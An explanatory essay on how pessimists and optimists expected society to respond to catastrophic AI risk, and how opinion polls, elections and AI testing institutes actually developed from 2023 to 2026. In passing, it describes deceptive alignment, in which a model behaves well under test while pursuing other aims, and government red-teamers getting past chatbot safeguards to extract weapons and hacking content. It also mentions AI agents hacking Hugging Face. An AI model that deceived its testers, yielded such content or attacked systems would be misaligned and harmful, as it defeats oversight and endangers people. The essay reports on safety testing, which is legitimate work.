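# How governments and institutions were expected to respond to AI risk, and how they did from 2023 to 2026

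## What did pessimists and optimists expect society to do?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which come from a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some researchers think these models or their successors could cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Catastrophic AI risk means the risk of such outcomes, as distinct from everyday harms such as fraud or bias. Besides the technical argument about the size of the risk, people disagree about whether governments, companies and the public would notice it in time and do anything useful. Here, a pessimist is someone who expected society to respond badly, and an optimist is someone who expected it to respond well. These terms refer only to expectations about society, so someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous can still be an optimist if they trust governments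 to deal with it.

Government and company responses to AI risk differ a lot in how binding they are, even though they can sound equally weighty when announced. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. Courts enforce it, and repealing it normally takes another vote. An executive order is a president's instruction to government agencies. It is quick to issue, but the next president can revoke it with a signature. A voluntary commitment is a company's promise, and the main penalty for breaking it is usually embarrassment. An international declaration records what governments say they intend and, unlike a treaty, creates no legal duty.

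Rules for frontier AI also need a way to identify the models they cover. They usually use a compute threshold, which covers any model whose training took more than a stated number of calculations. Engineers count these in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication, and lawmakers have set thresholds at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Thresholds are attractive because developers can estimate the figure before training starts. But compute only approximates what a model can do, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms produce the same ability with fewer calculations.

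### Smoke under the door

The best-known pessimist is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. In 2017 he argued that there is "no fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. He started from an experiment, published in 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted or reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

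Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky. Each person tries to look calm while checking the others, sees that they look calm too, and stays put. He thinks smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, but the alarm gets people to leave because it creates common knowledge. Everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows, that it is now socially safe to walk out.

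People who said it was too early to work on AI safety were implicitly waiting for a clear signal to start. Yudkowsky thought none would come, because every sign short of AGI itself would be open to dispute. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. Yudkowsky argued that if leading experts can miss what is coming in their own field, everyone else will do worse. Milestones in AI are also easy to explain away. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers mostly learned that chess takes less general intelligence than they had supposed. And the signs that leading researchers said would convince them, such as seeing how to build AGI with their current tools, would appear only when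 AGI had arrived or nearly had.

He had some evidence that confident talk of distant AGI rested on very little. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that it was far off, he asked for the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. There was a silence, and then two tentative answers. He also pointed to a survey of 352 machine learning researchers. Asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, they gave a date 121 years away for even odds; asked about every *task*, they said 44 years. (The comparison is a bit less damning than it looks. The "occupation" group had first answered questions about particular jobs, which may have pushed their final answer later.)

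Yudkowsky's "law of continued failure", the part of the essay that matters most for governments, holds that institutions that fail badly tend to keep failing even after another prompt to change. A country careless enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit password, he says, will not become competent after the next hundred million passwords leak. If this holds for AI, a warning shot (a harmful or alarming incident short of catastrophe) will not save anyone, though others dispute this. Yudkowsky also predicted that any general panic would arise by coincidence and focus on fairly trivial dangers, and that heads of major AI research groups would still be writing articles against alarm at the very end. The last prediction looks weaker since May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public warning about extinction.

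### Do fire alarms even work for fires?

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, agreed with about half of this and went after the metaphor. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment a fire alarm was ringing as well, and the participant surrounded by actors still stayed in the room. In another filmed test people heard an alarm and waited for somebody to tell them what to do, then moved readily when a person in a vest did. Ten people died in a Woolworths shop fire in 1979, all of them in the restaurant, where diners seem to have been reluctant to leave their meals. (She is unsure how well the evidence supports that explanation.)

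Grace suspects that when crowds do leave a building, they do so largely because of authority. Someone wrote a rule long before, when being cautious wasn't embarrassing. So people have to build alarms, and AI lacks one because nobody has built it. This leaves some room for hope, since people could still build one. A law with a trigger written in advance, such as a compute threshold, is a crude alarm of this kind.

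She also doubted that societies need one. Concern about the ozone layer, recombinant DNA and the climate grew without any single moment that freed everyone from embarrassment. A few people worried early and looked for evidence, others joined them, and joining became easier as the group grew. She thought that being watched makes people act less on a risk, but that concern across a whole society would still build, more slowly but "way more than none". She expected such worries to become partisan, with half the public embarrassed to show fear and the other half embarrassed not to.

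Grace was also unsure whether the experiment reveals a bias. Participants who sat still told the researchers that they had taken the smoke for steam or smog, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. There was no real fire, so the calm groups were, in a sense, right. Still, Grace did not promise a good outcome, and wrote that the usual process of evidence and discussion does not look obviously up to the challenge. Her main disagreement with Yudkowsky was over how opinion would change. He expected it to stay about as muddled until close to the end, while she expected it to change gradually. The letters, hearings and summit of 2023 look more like gradual change.

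### From neglect to inadequacy

After that, Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, changed its priorities. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy now came first. Its staff had become more pessimistic about solving alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) in time, and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", about agreements between governments to halt frontier development. That hope implies that the world might pay attention after all. In its communications strategy of the same year, MIRI set out to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide, and held that nothing less would prevent the destruction of humanity.

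By that standard, it is no surprise that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, wrote in August 2025 that governments had yet to muster "anything approaching a serious response". They said so in *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a web supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their explanation differs a little from the smoke-filled room, where people fail to act because nobody else looks worried. In their account, some people in Washington were worried, but each expected someone else to deal with the problem. Policymakers told them that the companies had their AIs under control, while people in the companies told them that regulation would fix the problem. They singled out Google's chief executive, who had called the underlying risk "pretty high" and reasoned that the higher it got, the more likely humanity was to rally.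 An adviser also told them in June 2025 that Congress mostly did not believe the companies' own statements that they were working on superintelligence.

### Barnett's inattentive humanity

In November 2023, Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, a group that tracks trends in AI, thought that pessimists' stories relied on a premise they seldom stated. He called it the assumption of an inattentive humanity, meaning that society will neglect the danger unless a small community of AI safety people intervenes. One of his examples was a scenario by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, in which someone uses an AI model to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets it as quickly as it would an oil spill. Stefan Schubert had objected that people understand oil spills, whereas this harm would come from a strange technology that gets more powerful every year. Barnett thought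 2023 had strengthened Schubert's point. The year had brought open letters, a congressional hearing, an executive order and a summit, though AI had done little harm and had barely affected the economy. The timing suggested to him that impressive language models had prompted this response, with no special push from activists.

He expected it to continue because he thought people plan ahead, often listen to informed experts, and naturally care about not being killed by AI. He also thought AI capabilities grow continuously and noticeably over years, which gives everyone time to study failures in weaker systems. He therefore predicted that rules would get stricter and wider in scope as capabilities rose.

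Barnett's argument depends mostly on AI growing gradually and visibly. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky had imagined a small team going into a basement with some deep new insights and coming out with an AI that could reprogram itself, after which everything would happen within weeks or hours. In that scenario, nobody would have anything to regulate until it was over. Barnett thought the scenario was very unlikely if taken literally, and he looks right, since frontier AI was developed by large companies that sell it to the public. But gradual progress so far doesn't rule out a sudden jump later, which would remove the time his argument assumes society will have to respond.

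Oliver Habryka, a pessimist, had told Barnett that he did not expect governments to adopt any testing regime robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under test while pursuing other aims. Barnett gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that the United States would adopt, before 2035, safety regulations with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He had in mind methods such as running the model in a simulation, disturbing its internal weights and questioning it again, checking its answers with a separate "lie detector" model, and inspecting its internal workings for hidden motives. He did not claim that any of them would be foolproof. His range is wide, and "sensible" is open to interpretation. Because the deadline is 2035, events from 2023 to 2026 cannot settle the forecast, but the trend in those years can still be evidence for or against it.

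Barnett was never optimistic about the quality of society's response. He cited as a warning the 1998 US copyright law that banned breaking digital locks even where the copying itself was legal. Critics blame that law for discouraging research on cryptography. By April 2024 he had gone further, arguing in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that the default response to AI would be strong, that advocacy risked pushing it too far, and that he could hardly name a technology that society clearly underregulates. A commenter suggested synthetic biology and gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. These are fair counterexamples, and they are awkward for his argument because they are close analogues of the catastrophic risks at issue.

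### Treating AI as normal

Yudkowsky and Soares had warned that officials might treat AI as a normal technology, which is what Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, recommend. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its large effects to take decades, because new methods have to become products and organisations then have to reorganise around them. This process is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in testing but then missed two thirds of cases, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. They argue that any system that interprets its instructions too literally will fail in low-stakes jobs long before anyone gives it high-stakes ones.

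"AI as Normal Technology" supports regulating high-stakes uses of AI when they appear ("we can and must regulate them"), as financial regulators did with new curbs on trading after the Flash Crash of 2010. It rejects nonproliferation, meaning policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licences to build it or bans on open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). The paper argues that the know-how is already widespread and costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily more draconian, and one leak would defeat it. It prefers resilience, the capacity of a society to take a shock and keep working, which includes better software defences, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. It calls deception by AI models, for which Barnett expected dedicated rules, "a mere engineering problem", though an important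 one.

The optimism of *AI as Normal Technology* therefore depends on ordinary institutions doing their usual work. The paper concedes that regulators were slow with social media and could act too late if AI is adopted very quickly for consequential tasks, so it lists the speed of adoption as something to watch. In slides with the same title, Narayanan answered the question of readiness for catastrophic risk with "We have work to do but we're on track".

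The pair sounded less comfortable in May 2026, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They still preferred resilience to "extraordinary" measures, by which they mean restrictions that act on anticipated harms, burden companies for what others might do with their products, or bypass normal lawmaking through executive orders and emergency powers. But they called the government's record on resilience "underwhelming". They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research, which both camps support. They blamed the veto points and procedure that have built up in Washington over decades. This is a serious concession, because their optimism relies on normal policymaking. If that is not happening, their case for optimism has become a case for what governments ought to do.

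### Four tests

Pessimists and optimists each made at least two different predictions. Some pessimists predicted neglect, while others predicted a real but far too weak response, which is harder to refute. Among the optimists, Barnett predicted strong new rules whether or not anyone lobbied for them, while Narayanan and Kapoor saw little need for special controls on the models themselves. A burst of new laws on frontier models would therefore support Barnett's prediction but be unwelcome to Narayanan and Kapoor.

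Four tests help to keep these claims apart: attention, action, force and durability.

| Test | Claim at stake | Counts for the claim | Counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attention:** did people notice the risk? | Society will neglect catastrophic risk until too late | Voters and leaders ignore it or treat it as fringe | Leaders and much of the public raise it unprompted, year after year |
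| **Action:** did anyone take measures? | Governments will regulate frontier AI by default | New laws and testing bodies deal with the most capable models | Governments produce speeches and studies, or deal only with everyday harms |
| **Action** | Ordinary institutions can cope without special controls on models | Existing agencies and courts contain new harms, and governments pay for resilience | Harms outrun them, or governments resort to emergency powers |
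| **Force:** do the measures bind? | The response will be too weak to matter | Companies can ignore the measures at little cost | A rule stops, delays or changes what a company does |
| **Durability:** did the measures last under pressure? | Rules will tighten as capabilities rise | Rules survive elections, lobbying and rivalry, and get stricter | Governments repeal, postpone or dilute them |

People will disagree most about whether the response was forceful enough, because their standards differ so much. MIRI asks for a worldwide shutdown, while Barnett's prediction requires only reasonable-looking regulations against the most salient risks. A law that fines a company for hiding its test results could therefore fulfill Barnett's prediction without satisfying MIRI. It is also unclear how to score a warning that no response would come if the warning itself helped cause one.

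In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training more powerful AI systems. A statement on the risk of extinction from AI followed in May, a US executive order on AI in October and the first international summit on AI safety in November. The European Union's AI law entered into force in August 2024, and California's governor vetoed a state AI bill that September. A new US president revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and California enacted a narrower law that September. By May 2026, there were rumours in Washington of another executive order, on voluntary testing of models before release.

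## Did the public stay indifferent?

Polls can show three different things about AI. Concern means people find it worrying. Salience means they rank it among the issues that matter most to them, which is a much stricter test, since people worry about many things they never raise with a politician. The third is whether AI changed how people voted. A pessimist who predicted neglect could therefore be wrong about concern and right about salience. Fear of catastrophe is a separate question, because someone can worry a lot about what AI will do to their job or electricity bill and never think about extinction.

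### Worry came early

In 2021, 37 percent of US adults told the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, that the increased use of AI made them more concerned than excited. By 2025 the share was 50 percent.

Fox News, which has a Democratic and a Republican firm run its polls jointly, has repeated other questions since 2023. In *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, a survey of 1,004 registered voters around the start of March 2026, 53 percent expected AI to change the way people live "a lot" in the next few years, up from 43 percent in 2023. People can expect change without fearing it, but in Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), a January survey of 1,005 voters, 63 percent lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, almost the same share as in 2023. Six in ten thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, and 6 percent thought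 it was too slow.

Some worries grew over the following months. Saad (2026) reported in Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, reported in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, up from 60 percent the previous December. Grace had expected worries about AI to become partisan, but views on regulation mostly had not, with 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanting more of it.

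People can want AI regulated without disliking it. Navigator's *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau 2026) found that 55 percent of Americans used AI tools at least once a week, and that 62 percent of frequent users in the October survey wanted more regulation. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reported that the share of people with an unfavorable view of AI rose from 41 percent in December 2025 to 51 percent in September 2026, then fell to 45 percent a month later.

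Americans may be a poor guide to everyone else. AllSides cites Stanford research covering 30 countries, in which only 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. That was the lowest figure of all, against an average of 54 percent and 81 percent in Singapore. The article treats this distrust as a clue to why Americans are so much more dubious about AI than other people. If so, US polls overstate how worried the rest of the world is. (Trust in government isn't a direct measure of fear, though. A relaxed Singaporean might think AI is dangerous and expect the state to deal with it.)

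The forecast of indifference was wrong about public concern, at least in the United States. The public there became concerned fairly early, before most people could point to any harm AI had done to them, as Barnett's argument about foresight would imply.

### Few people put it first

Americans were much slower to see AI as a political priority. In December 2025 Navigator gave them a list of issues and asked which five the president and Congress should focus on. Only 7 percent included AI. The share reached 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October, the fastest growth of any issue on the list that year. By then AI was level with crime and taxes but still far behind inflation, at 61 percent.

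Most of that rise came after August, so it could be a reaction to AI agents hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July. But an election campaign and a fight over data centers were under way at the same time, and these polls can't show which of these caused the rise.

As late as May, it was reasonable to doubt that public concern about AI mattered politically. *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cited a survey by the Democratic strategist David Shor in which AI ranked 29th among Americans' issues. It compared AI to social media, which Americans had disliked for ten years without any meaningful political action. This is a good reason not to read too much into polls about concern, and it still partly holds after the autumn figures.

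AI's rank also depends heavily on how many issues people may choose. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), registered voters rated each issue separately, so they could call all of them very important. Navigator asked people to choose five. Jain's poll for the magazine *The Argument*, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), let 3,008 registered voters choose two. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reported on a post-election survey in which the Republican firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their votes.

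| What people answered | When | AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very important" to my vote (Pew Research Center) | October 2026 | 44% | Economy, 84% |
| Among the top five issues (Navigator Research) | October 2026 | 21% | Inflation, 61% |
| Among the top two issues (Jain) | May–June 2026 | 6% | |
| What drove my vote (Cygnal, in Mills) | November 2026 | 1% | AI came last |

The 6 percent figure predates the autumn rise, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, AI does much better when people can say they care about it without having to choose it over other issues. Even in Pew's question, the least demanding of these, AI came eleventh out of sixteen issues.

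Gallup sets a still harder test by regularly asking Americans to name the most important problem facing the country without giving them a list. The results give a sense of what real alarm looks like. In the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46 percent named terrorism, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). By August 2026, less than 1 percent did.

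A commenter under Barnett's 2023 essay made a rough forecast that fewer than 10 percent of Americans would consider AI the most important issue in 2028, assuming AI had not transformed the world by then. Barnett replied that he was more interested in how strict, broad and good the regulations would be, and that a low percentage would not show that the regulations were poor. This is a fair reply, since governments regulate many things, such as aircraft maintenance, that almost nobody names as a national problem.

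The forecast is still open, and it looks closer than current polls suggest. A similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025), covers January 2028 and also counts people who name computers or technology in general. Metaculus users' estimate was 19.3 percent at one point and 11.7 percent at another, both above the commenter's threshold, though the lower one only just. In support of a low number, forecasters pointed out that all technology answers together had stayed below half a percent, and that even immigration drew only 14 percent and inflation 9. AI would therefore have to rise from almost nothing to the level of the country's biggest issues in under two years. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations predicts that AI will be the most important issue in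 the 2028 presidential election, while admitting that this will sound absurd to most Americans.

The forecast that the public would stay indifferent was about right until mid-2026, judging by how important people considered AI relative to other issues. It has looked weaker since, but one person in five ranking AI among their top five issues is still far from the public demanding action above all else.

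### Power bills on the ballot

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, after groups with AI money had spent heavily on both sides of the argument over regulation. NDTV Profit reported that two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reported that, in the same poll, 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33 percent called them a "major" factor, a total of 56 percent.

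NBC's figure is far higher than Cygnal's 1 percent, but both can be true. A voter who cared most about grocery prices could honestly tell NBC that data centers were a major factor and tell Cygnal that AI wasn't what drove their vote. Cygnal's respondents weren't friendly to the industry either. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

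The 56 percent figure is also very weak evidence about fear of catastrophe, because the question was about data centers, the warehouses full of computers that train and run AI models. People have many reasons for not wanting one nearby. In Boudreau's September survey, the leading worries were that data centers would use too much energy and raise utility costs (44 percent) and use up scarce water (38 percent). The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August 2026 survey in which 1,000 adults could explain their views in their own words. Sixty-five percent opposed a local data center. Twenty-eight percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Thirteen percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, and this is the only one of these groups that might include people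 worried about catastrophe.

Opposition to data centers was also very new. A Heatmap poll in September 2025 found 44 percent of the public in favor and 42 percent against, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). In November 2026, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. The evidence that AI could cause extinction did not change much in those fourteen months, but many more people had a data center project to object to.

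The public also worried about jobs. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, an April 2026 poll of 1,001 voters, found that 56 percent said AI hurt job creation and 63 percent said it hurt privacy. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that half of 5,062 adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who won a House seat, raised the risk to children, saying that AI might cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids".

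The election may not have been only about electricity. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that people who thought AI did more harm than good were also the ones who opposed local data centers, so that opposition may have reflected a wider unease. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said voters felt that the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI was doing. Some politicians also talked about catastrophe. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won easily, complained that tech titans were building bunkers while warning that their own AI risked human extinction.

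Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on problems such as catastrophic AI risk, thought AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the backlash against Republicans. Wiblin wants strong regulation, which may lead him to exaggerate, and his estimate is rather high compared with Pew's ranking. But in the August survey, people who opposed data centers were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. That doesn't prove the issue changed votes, since people can also adopt the view of a candidate they already like. Either way, newly elected members have some reason to act on AI, because Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) found that the 3,000 midterm voters surveyed favored more regulation of AI's risks by 48 points.

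### Extinction without urgency

Plenty of Americans do think that AI could end in disaster. In the March Fox News poll, 52 percent of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, against 47 percent who were not. In Jain's poll 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. In October, about eight in ten adults told the AP-NORC poll that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, as AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reported. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. (The institute campaigns on this issue, so its figure deserves more caution.)

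Each of these results comes from a single point in time, so they don't show whether fear of catastrophe grew after 2023. The answers are also easy to give, since almost nobody would tell a pollster that human control of AI is unimportant, and people in the AP-NORC poll were about as likely to want the government to protect workers. Fear of catastrophe is hard to isolate, too. In Navigator's October survey, 44 percent of people put "safety and security" among their top two worries, more than any other option, but that category grouped AI threatening humanity with scams and cyberattacks.

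The voters who most fear AI taking control may not be the ones who give AI the most weight when they vote. In the Fox News poll, concern about AI taking control was highest among very conservative voters (63 percent) and supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (61 percent). Yet Pew found that AI was very important to the vote of 54 percent of those backing Democratic candidates and only 34 percent of those backing Republicans. The polls were seven months apart, so some of the difference could reflect a real change in opinion, but it is another reason not to attribute the Democratic victory to fear of extinction.

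Jain's poll is the most revealing because the same people answered questions about both extinction and priorities. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but didn't put AI among their top two issues. Only about 2 percent both expected extinction and put AI in their top two, so most of the 6 percent who ranked it that high must have had other reasons.

Some pessimists wrongly expected the public to dismiss catastrophe as science fiction, but those who expected it not to press for action have been right so far. The voters in Jain's poll look a lot like the students who stayed in the smoke-filled room. Some voters probably didn't mean "likely" very seriously, and others may have seen nothing useful to do about the risk. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told AP that his biggest worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and that he didn't know where AI was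 going to end up and had no way to control it.

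## Did governments gain the ability to examine advanced AI?

The voters in those polls had no way of checking how dangerous AI was, and in 2023 most governments weren't much better placed. Sceptics doubted that this would change, because companies paid AI researchers far more than any ministry could and no law obliged companies to hand over unreleased models. Supporters placed their hopes in AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said that Britain's institute would examine new systems "so that we understand what each new model is capable of". But a government could get both the experts and the models and still be unable to stop a release, so its power to do that has to be judged separately.

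### Hiring the experts

Britain started with a Frontier AI Taskforce and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the first safety summit. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its work on catastrophic risk continued under the new name. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle still listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the undermining of human control among its subjects, but he ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a new team on criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

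By 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had about 100 employees, from intelligence agencies, universities and tech companies, and £360 million in government funding, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, went there from Harvard instead of taking a job in San Francisco.

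The American institute has been less stable. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the change as "pivoting away from 'safety'". By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is still a unit of the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

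The centre does have good people. Paul Christiano, who once led work on alignment at OpenAI, heads its AI safety work. But in April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new leader, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, the Commerce official who oversees the centre, took over temporarily, as Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reported. In October the administration was reportedly planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The move could bring the testers closer to decision-makers, but it could also make them less independent.

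The American centre gets about $10 million a year. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* puts this at about an eighth of the British AISI's annual budget, while Transformer puts British funding at almost six times the American figure.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Original name** | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| **Name in late 2026** | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
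| **Yearly budget** | Roughly $60–80 million, going by the two comparisons | About $10 million |
| **Staff** | Roughly 100 | Less than a third of Britain's |
| **Test reports** | Published | Halted by the administration in June 2026 |
| **Legal power to demand a model** | None | None |
| **Legal power to block a release** | None | None |

The sceptics were wrong about expertise, at least in Britain. In December 2025 AISI reported on two years of tests, summarised in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AI models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025. That year a model completed an expert-level task for the first time, of a kind that can require ten years' experience. The time AISI's staff needed to find a "universal jailbreak",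 a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, though they could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested.

### What happens in a test

Pre-release testing begins with a voluntary agreement. In spring 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover evaluations before and after a model's public release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

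Next, the company provides access to the model. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure what the model can do, since a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still be able to. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

Testers also need to know how well the safeguards work when they are on. The Indian Express describes four AISI experts asking a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of equipment and a step-by-step recipe. Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The testers share such results with the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. One reason for a company to cooperate is that it gets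 this expert testing for free.

CAISI's announcement sets no minimum time for testing and no procedure for handling an objection. In practice, a company can give the evaluators whatever time remains before its planned launch.

What the public learns afterwards depends on the country. AISI publishes its research. Companies also describe outside tests in system cards, the documents they release alongside new models. Transformer found that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credited AISI with finding multiple vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. (CAISI may have found some and reported them privately.)

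If AISI thinks a model is too dangerous to release, it can tell the company, ministers and the public, but it can do little else. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out in September 2026 that no British regulator has the power to test AI systems before release or to block the release of any that pose unacceptable risks, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

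### Access by invitation

The sceptics' doubts about access looked sound at first. At the 2023 summit, companies agreed to testing before release. But by 2024, according to Computer Weekly, a Commons committee was worried about reports that AISI could not access some developers' models in time.

Access then improved a lot. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it kept from the public for fear that it could find and exploit flaws in computer networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. So the institute had both early access and staff who could quickly produce useful findings. That summer the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that Britain was the only country outside the United States with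 access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access beforehand, although it had given access to similar American organisations. It was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift. The government, which had no legal means of getting the model, replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before. When an opposition leader asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the report in Parliament, he said that AI posed risks to national security but could also make people safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

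Three weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*. A senior US official said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, AISI could still examine the models, but only after the American review. The companies launched these models on 22 September, and access would be of little use to AISI if it came after the launch.

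AISI had regained early access to major American models by the time Narayan promised stronger safeguards later that autumn, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The supporters were mostly right about access, since governments could test many of the most important models before release. But they were given this access as a favour, and in September a company and a foreign government each showed it could withdraw it.

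Other countries are probably worse off. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up similar institutes. Several of them joined Britain and the United States in an international network in 2024 to work on common testing methods, but membership doesn't entitle them to access to a model. Even Britain, which has a separate memorandum with the American centre on sharing research and testing, had to wait in September.

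### Nobody has to listen

The sceptics have the stronger argument about government power, but the American case shows that a government can hold up a frontier model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect cut off foreign users. The administration also delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it.

But the government's testers had little influence on these decisions. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and the results barely affected what happened. The outcome depended on which officials and business leaders had influence with the president. This is a strange way to run a safety regime, because an administration that can block a model without considering the evidence can also approve one that way.

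The executive order rumoured in May did little to change this. President Trump signed it on 2 June, and it called for a classified process to measure AI's cyber abilities and a *voluntary* framework for early government access to frontier models, as a congressman explained at a hearing transcribed in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026).

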